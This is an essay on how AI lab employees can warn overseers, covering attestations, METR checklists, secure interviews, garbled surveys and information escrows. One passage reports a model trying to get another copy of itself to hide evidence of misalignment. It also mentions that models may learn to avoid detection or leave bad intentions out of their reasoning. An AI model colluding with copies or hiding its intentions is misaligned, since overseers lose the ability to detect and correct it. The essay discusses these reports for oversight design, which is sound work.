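Any lab employee can resign without needing a contract or statute that allows it. A resignation is also a more believable warning than a complaint, because the employee gives up her salary, unvested shares and influence inside the company. She would be less willing to do that if she did not believe her own warning.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, when the company was reportedly heading for a stock market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Nolan, Coxon believed that Anthropic's staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first", while OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions.

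Outsiders can seldom tell how much an employee gave up by resigning. The employee may already have sold valuable shares, have another job waiting, or expect to do well as a public critic. Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI was unusually convincing because he told people what fraction of his family's wealth was at risk.

The reasons for leaving are even harder to convey. If Coxon had left over a confidential incident, he might have had to write much the same post, and a regulator could not have told the two cases apart.

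Digital Market Reports wrote in October that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early that month, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Robinson's departure should probably worry an overseer more than a typical engineer's because of his job. But a broken culture could mean that a published safety report is wrong, or that the reports are sound and executives ignore them.

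A lawyer making a noisy withdrawal would name the document she no longer stood behind. A safety researcher could try the same thing by writing, "I no longer support the conclusions of the March safety report." That statement reveals no test result, but the lab could argue that it hints at one, and a non-disparagement clause would almost certainly forbid it. Under the SEC's 2002 proposal, a lawyer's notice would not have breached attorney-client privilege. Lab employees would need a similar assurance in their contracts, perhaps limited to notices sent to the board or a regulator.

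An employee can also use resignation as a signal only once. She loses access to new information when she leaves, and the field moves so fast that her knowledge may be out of date within months. Her successor may not know about the dispute, which is why the SEC wanted companies to tell replacement lawyers about it. If the most worried people leave first, the lab keeps those least likely to raise an alarm.

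Coxon's colleagues added weight to his warning at less risk to themselves. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI models' reasoning, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Because Marks risked less than Coxon, his statement may be slightly weaker evidence of conviction, but he kept his job and his access and could speak up again. The SEC's proposal similarly let a company's own lawyers disown a false document and stay. Koniak and colleagues agreed, provided that the lawyer stopped working on the matter she had reported.

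## Periodic attestations by executives and staff

In a periodic attestation, an overseer or the company itself asks everyone in a chosen group to sign the same statement on a fixed date. By contrast, an employee who resigns or lets a canary lapse has to act first, and her managers can see that she did.

Because everyone gets the question, answering it does not single anyone out, and an employee no longer has to decide whether her worry is serious enough to take to a regulator. Refusing to answer also becomes informative. If 60 testers receive a form and 57 sign it, three had the chance to confirm the statement and did not. An overseer learns much less from a hotline that nobody calls, since the 60 may have no concerns or may be afraid to call. Hiding a problem also becomes harder, because an employee would have to sign a false statement, whereas she could ignore a hotline without lying.

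### What executives sign under Sarbanes-Oxley

The best-known attestations come from American securities law. In June 2002, after Enron's collapse, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports. A month later Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made a similar duty permanent for both officers at every company that files regular reports with the SEC.

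Under section 302, each officer certifies with every quarterly and annual report that:

- she has reviewed the report;
- to her knowledge, it contains no false statement of a material fact and no misleading omission, and the accounts fairly present the company's finances;
- the signing officers have set up controls that bring material information to them from the people below, and have evaluated how well these work;
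- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with an important role in those controls.

Section 906 adds a shorter statement that the report complies with the law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who signs it knowing it is untrue faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the officer acts wilfully. Section 302 has no criminal penalty of its own, but the SEC can sue over a false certification.

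The head of a company with 50,000 staff could honestly say she knows of no errors if nobody reports them to her, so section 302 makes her vouch for the controls as well as the numbers.

Many companies respond by collecting sub-certifications, which the Act does not require. Each quarter the heads of divisions and departments sign smaller versions of the chief executive's statement for their own areas, and some of them first collect signatures from their own staff. A regional sales manager might sign a statement that she has recorded every sale in the right quarter and knows of no fraud. This gives her a regular occasion to report problems to her superiors. The chief executive can also cite the signed statements as a defence if the accounts turn out to be false.

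### What the signatures achieved

Studies of the 2002 order disagree about whether investors learned anything from it. Utpal Bhattacharya and two co-authors found in 2007 that share prices did not react unusually, whether companies certified or failed to. Investors had apparently already worked out whose accounts to distrust. Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied only the 42 bank holding companies under the order and found that their shares rose a fraction of a percent more than expected when they certified. Outsiders find it hard to value a bank's loans, so they may learn more from a bank's sworn statement than from those of other companies. Labs' unpublished test results are at least as hard to inspect, so Hirtle's finding is more relevant here, though it rests on a small sample from a single summer.

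Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys reported in 2008 that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies managed their reported earnings less through flattering accounting estimates and more through real business decisions, such as cutting research budgets or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The Act changed so much at once that nobody can say how much of this shift the executives' signed certifications caused. A lab whose staff attest to one set of tests might similarly move its risky work to where those tests do not apply.

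There is also no good evidence that a form's layout makes people honest. A much-cited 2012 paper reported that people lie less when they sign at the top of a declaration instead of the bottom. The same researchers and two colleagues could not reproduce the effect with 1,235 participants in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found signs of fabricated data in one of its experiments.

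Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. HealthSouth, an Alabama hospital chain, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former chief financial officers testified against Scrushy, but his lawyers argued that they had deceived him, and in June 2005 a jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. Four years later, in a civil lawsuit with a lower standard of proof, a judge held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion.

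The acquittal made section 906 look weak, since prosecutors have to prove what the signer knew. But the certification had an effect at HealthSouth well before the trial. In August 2002 its chief financial officer, Weston Smith, balked at certifying accounts he knew were false and threatened to resign. Smith says Scrushy persuaded him, and he signed. In March 2003 he went to federal prosecutors.

### What a stock market listing would add

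On 26 October 2026, Anthropic publicly filed to list its shares. Once it is listed, its chief executive and chief financial officer will have to sign both certifications with each quarterly and annual report.

The certifications reach beyond the accounts, because the reports must also describe the company's main risks and the controls must cover everything the company has to disclose, but neither officer will have to certify that a model is safe. In February 2023 the video game maker Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle SEC charges, partly because it had no adequate process for collecting complaints of workplace misconduct and passing them to the people who wrote its reports. The SEC did not allege that any report was misleading. By the same logic, a listed lab would need a way to get news of serious safety incidents to the people who draft its filings. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce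 dissented from the Activision settlement because she saw no obvious limit to the kinds of information the SEC's reasoning might cover, and the agency's current leaders may share her view.

The SolarWinds case is closer to a lab's situation. Russian hackers had used the software company to reach its customers, and in 2023 the SEC sued it and its head of security, Timothy Brown. The SEC alleged, among other things, that executives had relied on sub-certifications Brown signed about security controls. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, holding that the law on internal accounting controls does not extend to cybersecurity. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. A lab's head of safety testing could sign the same kind of document each quarter, but a court might well decide that securities law gives it little force.

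California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally and to send the state a summary every quarter, but it does not specify what information about those models to include (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). No executive has to swear to the summary personally.

### What labs have confirmed for METR

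METR already collects something like attestations from labs, though from the company as a whole rather than from named people. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions behind METR's conclusions. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) records that the answers made the evaluators more confident that their results were not misleading.

For its review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in the same year, METR asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each item on a similar checklist, with a short explanation. One item was that Anthropic had not directly trained the model's written reasoning to win human approval. Another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests at any point in its training. A catch-all item was that Anthropic was withholding nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging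 how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be.

In one answer, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer resulted from a misunderstanding among Anthropic's staff. A fixed list of questions can thus reveal errors that nobody was trying to hide, as long as somebody follows up on the answers.

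METR also tried to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact both volunteers and other staff privately. By publication, METR had managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. It had also asked Anthropic to let staff read the company's answers. That gives more people a chance to spot a mistake, but an interviewee who has read the official answer can repeat it. An evaluator would do better to interview people first and circulate the answers afterwards. METR could not publish the answers.

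In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR (2026) updated answers to a questionnaire of key claims about its model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had to approve METR's post about the model. The disclosed incidents included cases where the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR warned that it might become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. Staff at a lab whose model had learned this could truthfully attest that they had seen no deception.

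According to the trade blog SmarterX, Anthropic also surveyed 16 of its employees when it judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a capability threshold, and none thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. They reported productivity gains of 30 to 700 percent. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Staff can attest much more reliably to whether a test took place than to what a model will be able to do in the coming months.

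### Christiano's underlined statements

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a public version in a February 2018 blog post, "Honest organizations". A company underlines the statements it wants outsiders to rely on. Its employees may anonymously attach caveats or contradictions, which the public sees beside the statements. Beth Barnes of METR endorsed the idea in 2024, especially for promises about when a lab would halt development, such as a pledge to pause at a given level of capability until certain safeguards were ready.

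If a lab underlines "We test every model for help with biological weapons before release," an employee might add "Not the version we released in June" or "True, but the testers had two days." The lab can then correct the statement, respond to the caveat, or leave readers to judge for themselves. Readers also learn from what the lab chooses not to underline. If its website promises "world-class safety" without underlining it, they can treat the promise as advertising.

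The proposal lets employees object but does not require them to respond, so a statement without caveats could mean that everyone agrees with it or that nobody has read it. Combining it with an attestation would help. If the lab had to show the statement to every eligible employee and publish how many had confirmed it, the absence of caveats would be stronger evidence of agreement.

Confidentiality is the harder problem, because an employee's public caveat to a lab's statement can reveal a secret, and a lawyer who screens caveats for secrets can also remove those that are merely embarrassing. One compromise would be to publish only a mark showing that an employee disputes the statement, and to send her explanation to an overseer. An outside host should run the website, since its logs could reveal who wrote each caveat. Even then, a caveat about a test that only three people saw would give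 its writer little anonymity. The lab should be allowed to reply, because someone with a grudge could post a false caveat. No frontier lab appears to have tried this scheme.

### Interviews on the overseer's premises

Interviews allow follow-up questions, which a signed form does not. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and his co-authors describe how states that distrust each other could arrange regular interviews with AI staff. They assume that a government might bug its employees' computers or film their screens, which would defeat even encrypted email. The developer would therefore regularly send staff to an office that the other side has secured, perhaps near their workplace.

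Every visit lasts the same time, so that whistleblowers can't be identified by how long they stay. The two sides agree beforehand on what the interviewer may ask and what employees may reveal. Employees can describe a violation in general terms and point to information worth investigating, but they may not hand over models, data or code. To protect itself, the developer can ask its staff afterwards whether the interviewer pressed them for trade secrets.

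An employee who does not know that the developer has broken a rule may still know something that contradicts what it told the other side, so the interviewer has her check the developer's declarations about her own work. In a low-tech version, the developer loads the declarations onto a computer, and she reads them in a room with a representative from each side, neither of whom can see the screen. This keeps the interviewer from learning secrets and the developer from seeing which passages she lingers over. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, lets the other side check that she read the same declarations it received.

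The method relies on the difficulty of getting many people to lie consistently. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named more than 1,250 contributors to its first Gemini models. But a developer could give a forbidden project to a small, loyal team. There may also be fewer people to interview as AI takes over more of the engineering.

A lab could adopt much of this without a treaty. It would need to give staff paid time for the visits and state in their contracts that answering the agreed questions does not breach their confidentiality duty.

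### A sample attestation

An overseer could send the following form each quarter to everyone who tested, monitored or approved a given model:

> Between 1 October and 31 December 2026 I worked on testing, monitoring or approving Model M. To my knowledge:
>
> 1. The company completed every test that its safety framework requires before anyone used Model M, inside or outside the company.
> 2. The executives who approved Model M saw every result that crossed a threshold in the framework.
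> 3. The company has reported every incident that the law or the framework requires it to report.
> 4. Nobody has told me how to answer this form, or moved me to other work because I raised a concern.
> 5. I know of no other fact that makes these statements misleading.

She answers each statement with "confirm", "cannot confirm" or "decline", and gives no reasons. The overseer treats a blank as "decline" after one reminder.

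Suppose 100 people answer the first statement, and 10 of them know that the lab skipped a required test. With invented but plausible numbers, the answers might look like this:

| Answer | People who know | People who don't | Chance that someone giving this answer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | 4 | 78 | 5% |
| Cannot confirm | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Decline | 2 | 6 | 25% |

A confirmation is mildly reassuring, and if it proves false, the overseer has a dated record of who signed it. "Cannot confirm" is the strongest warning, though it may only mean that the signer never saw the tests. The overseer can check by asking which results the signer's job gave them access to. A refusal is harder to interpret, because some people decline on a lawyer's advice or because they dislike forms. A refusal means more if the person confirmed the same statement in each of the last three quarters.

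The overseer could not learn much from the totals alone. About 13 of the 100 would fail to confirm even if nobody knew of a skipped test, compared with 18 in the example. The overseer has to look at which statement people would not confirm and which teams they work in.

The lab would have to agree to the form, since even a ticked box conveys something about confidential work. An employee is in a stronger position if the form goes to a federal agency, because deliberately lying to the agency about something material is a crime. If a manager pressures her to sign a false form, she can say that she is not willing to commit a crime. California's section 1102.5, which protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal acts, would then probably protect her refusal to sign. She has neither argument if the form goes to a private evaluator.

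### Ways to defeat the form

A lab can truthfully answer a narrower question than the one it was asked. When METR asked about whistleblowing over the sabotage report, Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety policy related to sabotage risks or their mitigation. That may have been the whole truth, but it would not cover a complaint that the report misled readers without breaking the policy. Overseers should write the statements themselves and include a catch-all like the fifth one above. It also helps to ask for quantities, which are either right or wrong, because a phrase like "appropriate oversight" can describe almost anything. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs disclose what proportion of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews, and whether models usually run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human steering.

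Any executive who avoids reading the test results can claim ignorance, as Scrushy did. Making executives certify the reporting process, as section 302 does, partly prevents this. In 2014 the SEC charged two officers of QSGI, a small computer equipment company in Florida, with falsely certifying that they had told the auditors about all significant weaknesses in its controls. The SEC did not need to show that they had falsified the accounts. A lab could also keep its testers ignorant by splitting up their work. If each signer lists the results she saw that quarter, the overseer can ignore confirmations from people who saw nothing, and will notice if access shrinks.

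People who sign the same form every three months stop reading it. The overseer could reword some statements each time and occasionally include one that a careful signer could not confirm, such as a statement that gives the wrong date for a test. If nearly everyone confirms it, their other confirmations are probably unreliable too. Staff would resent too many of these tricks, and interviewing a few signers after each round may be more useful. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to improve their performance when they expected an audit.

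The forms should go straight to the overseer, who gives the lab only totals, so that managers never see individual answers and cannot punish people for them. In a team of four, though, managers could infer from a total of three confirmations that one of only four people did not confirm. The overseer can merge small teams or add random noise to the answers, though either makes the results less precise.

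Finally, a lab may try to choose who answers. Anthropic's call for volunteers was a reasonable way to find knowledgeable people at short notice, but volunteers are likely to be the people most comfortable with what they have to say. Random selection avoids this if the sample is large enough. If 5 people out of 100 know of a problem, one random interview has a 5 percent chance of reaching one of them, and 20 interviews have a 68 percent chance of reaching at least one. If each of the five is only 50 percent likely to speak up, the chance that 20 interviews reveal the problem falls to 41 percent. If the lab draws up the list, it can reduce that chance to zero by leaving those five people off. The overseer should therefore draw the sample from payroll records and check it against the contributors named in the lab's published papers.

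## Randomised reporting that protects the person who reports

In a small team, an anonymous "cannot confirm" can expose the person who sends it, and so can an overseer's response. Suppose three engineers know that a lab skipped a required test. One of them tells a regulator in confidence, and a week later the regulator asks for that test's logs. Although the regulator names nobody, the lab has only three suspects, and its managers may remember which of them argued for the test. Anonymous forms and secure phone lines protect a report on its way to the overseer, but they do not hide the overseer's response.

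Adding randomness to the process can give the employee plausible deniability, meaning an observer cannot tell with confidence whether she reported. The randomness can be in the answers or in the overseer's choice of whom to inspect.

### Randomised response

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. In one version, each person rolls a die in private, says "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise answers truthfully. The surveyor never sees the die, so he cannot tell whether a particular "yes" is true. But he knows that about a third of people rolled a 1 or 2, so he can estimate how many would have truthfully answered "yes".

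The method fails if people ignore the die. A frightened employee who rolls a 1, and so is supposed to say "yes", can say "no" anyway. If everyone without a complaint does that, only people with a real complaint say "yes", and they can no longer attribute their answer to the die. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that people often disobey such instructions and give the safest answer.

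Chassang and Zehnder (2024) argue in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* that randomised response is in theory no better than asking people directly. In their laboratory experiments, it did better than the theory predicted, perhaps because some people follow instructions even when it does not suit them.

### Hard garbling

With hard garbling, the survey software, rather than the respondent, adds the randomness. After she answers the question, the software switches a fixed share of "no concern" answers to "concern". It never switches a "concern" answer to "no concern", so every concern that respondents report stays in the data.

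Suppose 100 lab employees fill in a form, 5 of them have a real concern, and the switch rate is 20 percent. The software records all 5 concerns and switches about 19 of the other 95 answers, so the overseer can expect 24 reports. She cannot tell which are real, but she can estimate how many there are:

estimated concerns = (reports − switch rate × staff) ÷ (1 − switch rate) = (24 − 20) ÷ 0.8 = 5

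If the lab obtains the answers and finds "concern" beside Alice's name, there is only a 21 percent chance (5 in 24) that she really raised one. That assumes the lab had no particular reason to suspect her. If her manager had thought there was a 50 percent chance that she had raised a concern, he would now be 83 percent sure.

The estimate is also imprecise. The number of switched answers varies by chance, which gives the estimate a standard error of about 5 in a group of 100, too large to tell 5 concerns from none. In a company of 1,000 with 50 real concerns, the standard error is about 15, which is small enough to tell 50 concerns from none.

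An overseer can get a much better estimate by fixing the number of switched answers in advance, which Boudreau and colleagues call blocked garbling. If the software picks exactly 20 of the 100 forms and records "concern" on them whatever the answer, the standard error falls to about 1. But this gives employees less protection if the answers leak. If the software picked exactly one form in a team of five and two concerns were recorded, at least one is genuine. Each of those two people has at least a 50 percent chance of having reported a concern.

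Boudreau and colleagues give two reasons why garbling should give frightened people less to lose by telling the truth and so make them more willing to speak. A recorded concern becomes weaker evidence against them, and silence becomes less safe because the software may record a concern even if they raised none.

### Why an overseer should not react too sharply

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses what happens when a wrongdoer can threaten to retaliate after any intervention. Suppose a regulator inspects a lab only if the one employee who knows about a problem reports it. Her manager can warn her that she will lose her job if an inspector turns up. He doesn't have to carry out the threat if she stays silent, but she has to take it seriously because an inspection would prove that she spoke. A regulator that responds too readily to reports may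 therefore stop receiving them.

A manager's threat to punish an employee if the regulator inspects works less well when the regulator sometimes inspects without a report. The manager would then sometimes have to punish an employee who had kept quiet, and the employee would have less reason to keep quiet if doing so might not save her job.

Boudreau and colleagues draw a two-step plan from this theory. An overseer starts with light enforcement and makes her response less dependent on reports until people are willing to complain. She then increases enforcement without making it more revealing. For example, a regulator could begin by inspecting 5 percent of reported labs and 1 percent of the others each quarter. Once reports arrive, it could raise the rates to 50 and 10 percent. In both cases, an inspection is five times as likely after a report, so it gives the lab no stronger evidence than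 before that someone reported it.

### The experiment in Bangladeshi garment factories

The best field evidence on hard garbling comes from Bangladesh, where Boudreau and colleagues asked garment workers about harassment by their supervisors. A manufacturer with more than 25,000 workers let them survey staff at two plants. They phoned workers outside working hours and interviewed 2,245 people, 63 percent of those they tried to recruit.

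The researchers randomly assigned workers to nine combinations of survey methods, which varied three things:

- whether the system used hard garbling, with a switch rate of 20 percent, or recorded answers as given;
- whether the interviewer first chatted about family and hobbies to build trust, and for how long;
- whether the survey asked for the worker's team and supervisor.

Interviewers told workers in the garbling groups that the system would record at least one in every five answers as "yes", so nobody who said "yes" would be the only one. The table shows the results after the researchers corrected for switched answers:

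| Harassment by a supervisor in the past year | Reported in the ordinary survey | Effect of hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | +4.5 points (45% more) |
| Physical | 1.5% | +4.4 points (290% more) |
| Sexual | 1.8% | +4.8 points (271% more) |

Building trust and leaving out the team and supervisor had no clear effect on their own.

Garbling might have worked only because it confused workers, or because the script also told them the system was safe. Confusion does not seem to explain much. About 91 percent answered both comprehension questions correctly, and when the researchers counted every confused worker's answers as "no", the effects were still between 3.6 and 3.8 points. Interviewers also asked everyone another sensitive question without garbling, about supervisors who obstructed leave requests. Workers in the garbling groups were no more likely to complain about that, which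 suggests they understood when the protection applied. The researchers accept that they cannot fully rule out an effect of the general reassurance.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that victims seemed isolated. If one surveyed worker in a team reported sexual harassment, there was only an 8 percent chance that another did too. They conclude that an organisation that waits for several victims to come forward would miss most cases, which is a concern for any escrow that requires matching reports. But the calculation covers only about seven workers per team, out of an average of 53. The garbled answers imply that 7.7 percent of workers would report sexual harassment, or about four in a full team, so victims may have been less isolated than the 8 percent figure suggests.

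In *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025) report finding the main effect again in a community survey and a pilot. They also planned a trial with 5,377 workers to compare switch rates of 1 and 20 percent. The trial includes a question about fatal accidents, and they can check the answers against newspaper reports to see whether garbling produces false answers. They meant to finish the main survey by February 2026 but do not appear to have published the results.

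A low switch rate would give an overseer much better data. At 1 percent, about 84 percent of the recorded concerns in the earlier example would be genuine. But employees would then have little deniability, and lab staff would probably notice this more readily than factory workers who averaged less than seven years of schooling. A safety researcher may also need to report something that only three people could know, whereas a garment worker describes what a supervisor did to her.

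### What a lab can infer from inspections

Hard garbling protects an employee if her answer leaks. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, consider a lab that never sees reports directly but watches whom the auditor inspects. They assume the lab wants to work out whether one particular employee filed a report, and already knows the auditor's method and all the other reports.

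Richter and Kusner's guarantee depends on a number called delta. The probability that the lab concludes the employee reported may be at most delta higher if she did than if she did not, whatever rule the lab uses to interpret the inspections. They prove that watching the inspections can then improve the lab's chance of guessing correctly by at most half of delta. With a delta of 0.1, a lab that would otherwise guess correctly half the time can be right at most 55 percent of the time.

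This is a limit on average accuracy, so some people may still be very poorly protected. An auditor who kept nine reports in ten completely secret and published the tenth with its author's name would meet the definition with a delta of 0.1. Richter and Kusner do not propose anything like that, but an overseer choosing a method should check the worst case as well as delta.

One simple way to meet the guarantee is to inspect a random target most of the time and the most-reported target otherwise. A target can be a whole lab, or a team or safety process within it. Richter and Kusner prove that this method is barely better than choosing targets at random.

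With five targets and a delta of 0.1, each target has a 20 percent chance of inspection if there are no reports. A single report can raise its target's chance by at most delta, to 30 percent. This method gives the most-reported target the same chance whether it leads by one report or a hundred, so that chance never exceeds 30 percent. The auditor therefore picks the wrong target at least 70 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if she ignores the reports.

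Richter and Kusner's alternative puts the randomness into the counts:

1. The auditor keeps a running count of the reports about each target and adds random noise to it.
2. She inspects the target with the highest noisy count.
3. She resets that target's count to zero and starts again with fresh noise.

The noise can hide one report but not a large lead. With their settings for 100 rounds and a delta of 0.1, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 10 reports. If only one of the five targets has any reports, its chance of inspection is roughly:

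| Reports about the target | Noisy counts | Mostly random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 30% at most |
| 4 | 30% | 30% at most |
| 16 | 68% | 30% at most |
| 32 | 96% | 30% at most |

With either method, a single report has little effect on whether an inspection happens, and no better design can avoid this. If one report could raise the chance of an inspection by more than delta, an inspection would reveal too much about whether someone had filed that report.

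In Richter and Kusner's main simulation, an auditor chose among 50 targets in each of 1,000 rounds. One target averaged one report per round, and each of the others averaged 0.2. Choosing by the noisy counts worked nearly as well as always inspecting the most-reported target, and much better than mostly random selection. But the simulated auditor received almost 11 reports per round. An overseer of AI labs who gets a handful of serious reports a year would gain little from this method. Richter and Kusner could not obtain real audit data to test the method.

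The method also counts all reports equally, so ten complaints about late paperwork outweigh one about a missing test for biological weapons risks. An overseer could count the most serious concerns separately, but those counts would be too small to distinguish from the noise.

The guarantee covers only what the lab can infer from being chosen for inspection. If the inspector goes straight to the skipped test, the lab can guess that somebody mentioned it, even though the choice of lab was randomised. She would do better to ask for the same broad set of records at every inspection. The lab may also have other evidence, such as access logs or messages on an employee's phone.

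### Small teams, repeat reports and distrust

Hard garbling protects people poorly in small teams. If only one member of a five-person team raises a concern and the switch rate is 20 percent, there is a 41 percent chance that the software switches none of the other four answers, leaving hers as the only recorded concern. Because the software never deletes a concern, every recorded "no concern" is genuine. A manager who sees the answers and learns from another source that somebody on the team complained can therefore identify her. With a switch rate of 50 percent, the chance that hers is the only recorded concern falls to 6 percent, but half of the people with no concern would appear to have one.

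Repeated surveys weaken the protection. If employees answer the same question every quarter and the software makes a fresh random choice each time, a person with a lasting concern will have one recorded every quarter, while few others will. If 5 percent of staff have such a concern, the chance that someone with a concern recorded in every survey really has one rises from 21 percent after one survey to 57 percent after two and 97 percent after four. The software could reuse its first random choice for each person, but then a change from "no concern" to "concern" would reveal a genuine concern. As with attestations, it is safer to give the lab only totals.

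Richter and Kusner's guarantee also weakens when an employee files several reports. With a delta of 0.1, five reports from the same person raise the limit on the lab's gain in accuracy from 5 to 25 percentage points. An auditor can compensate with a smaller delta, but the added noise makes everyone's reports less useful.

All this assumes that employees trust whoever runs the system. They cannot see whether the software switches answers or secretly keeps the originals. Even in the Bangladeshi experiment, one interviewer did not follow the procedure for entering answers, and the researchers had to discard 101 interviews. As with Christiano's caveats, an outside body should host the survey and let experts inspect the code. Randomised response requires less trust because each person controls her own die. Boudreau and colleagues think it may be the better choice for one-off surveys by organisations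 that respondents do not trust.

People who report must trust Richter and Kusner's auditor even more, because she holds the real reports. If she leaks them, the noise in her inspections does not protect the people who made them.

### What a noisy report can justify

A recorded concern with a 21 percent chance of being genuine does not justify punishing anyone. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that a company could respond by sending a manager to training or reviewing his work more thoroughly, but not by firing him. Someone overseeing an AI lab could ask for test logs or interview a random sample of staff. If she finds in the logs that the lab skipped a test, she can act on that evidence whether or not the original concern was genuine.

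Mild responses also give people less reason to lie. Someone who wants a rival's job gains little if the rival is only sent to a training course. False accusations are still a problem, and they slightly but persistently distorted the results of Chassang and Zehnder's experiments.

Pei and Strulovici (2019) argue in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* that severe penalties can even make honest reports less informative. In their model, an offender who faces a very large penalty is less likely to abuse one person if he has already abused another, while each victim is more willing to report if others do too. Victims then have to guess whether anyone else will come forward, and their reports reveal almost nothing. One remedy the paper proposes is a smaller penalty.

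Garbled answers cannot replace signed attestations, because an employee cannot vouch for a record that the software may have changed. They also work slowly, because an overseer who learns from them that unusually many people at a lab are worried must then look for the cause. An employee who knows that a dangerous model will launch next week needs someone to act on her report alone, but these methods protect her by ensuring that a single report changes very little.

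## Escrowed disclosures released on a condition

An information escrow lets an employee write down everything she knows without having to be the only person who reports it. The holder keeps her report sealed until a release condition is met, typically that a second report about the same problem arrives.

### How an escrow works

Suppose an engineer learns that her lab skipped a required test, and fears that nobody else will say so.

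1. She writes an account and deposits it with the holder, along with her contact details and a label for matching, such as the lab's name and "skipped test".
2. The holder records the date and time. If the matter comes to light two years later, this time-stamp shows that she did not make up her story afterwards.
3. The holder stores the account unread, usually in encrypted form.
4. The holder watches for the release condition, for example by checking whether a colleague has deposited a report with the same label.
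5. Once the condition occurs, the holder delivers the reports to whoever the depositors agreed should get them, perhaps a regulator or a lawyer.

### The fear of going first

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) develops the idea mainly for victims of sexual harassment. It gives two reasons why someone who would support another person's complaint might refuse to complain first. A lone accuser is easier to discredit and punish. She may also doubt that what happened to her was wrong until she hears that it troubled others. Lab employees can have both problems. An evaluator who thinks a test was too short may wonder whether she misunderstood the plan.

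A depositor does not know whether she is first, but she knows that nobody will act on her report until there is another. Secret deposits also give investigators better evidence, because depositors cannot copy each other unless they have talked. When a public accusation prompts others, investigators have to ask whether the later accusers copied the first.

However, some reports never find a match. Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university where 10 percent of victims would complain openly. They assumed that an escrow with a threshold of two reports would attract 15 percent of the victims who would otherwise stay silent and 5 percent of those who would otherwise complain openly. The escrow raised the average chance that the university would investigate a harasser from 27 to 31 percent, but about three quarters of the deposits stayed in escrow permanently. Raising the threshold to three increased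 that share to 97 percent.

These inputs were guesses collected informally from professors and students, and the result depends on them. If 30 percent of the people who complained openly had switched to the escrow, investigations would have become slightly rarer. An escrow for lab employees could do the same harm if it attracted people who would otherwise have gone straight to a regulator.

### How many reports to wait for

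If ten people know about the skipped test and each independently deposits a report with probability 0.2, the holder has an 89 percent chance of receiving at least one report (1 − 0.8^10), a 62 percent chance of at least two, and a 32 percent chance of at least three. The table shows how these figures change with people's willingness to deposit.

| Chance that each witness deposits | At least one report | At least two | At least three |
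|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 65% | 26% | 7% |
| 20% | 89% | 62% | 32% |
| 30% | 97% | 85% | 62% |

People who are afraid of being alone will not report at the same rate under every threshold, so a threshold of one, which amounts to ordinary reporting, may not be the best choice even though it looks best in every row. If only 5 percent of witnesses would report alone but 20 percent would deposit a disclosure that is released only alongside another, an escrow with a threshold of two raises the chance of a warning from 40 to 62 percent. A threshold of three would have to raise the deposit rate to 30 percent to do equally well. If more than about 9 percent would report alone, the lab's overseer would be more likely to get a warning through ordinary reporting than through the escrow with a threshold of two.

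Like a canary that needs two lapses, the escrow is much less effective when few people know the secret. If three witnesses each have a 20 percent chance of depositing a disclosure, and release requires two deposits, the chance of a match is 10 percent. If each instead had a 5 percent chance of reporting through ordinary channels, the chance of at least one warning would be 14 percent.

Depositors could also choose their own thresholds. Arun, Kate and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*, favour this because someone accusing her employer may not feel much safer with one fellow accuser than with none, and might want 50. In their design, the holder releases a group of reports only when the group is large enough to meet the threshold of every report in it. Three reports with thresholds of two, three and five would all stay sealed. If a fourth arrived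 with a threshold of three, the holder would release it along with the reports whose thresholds were two and three.

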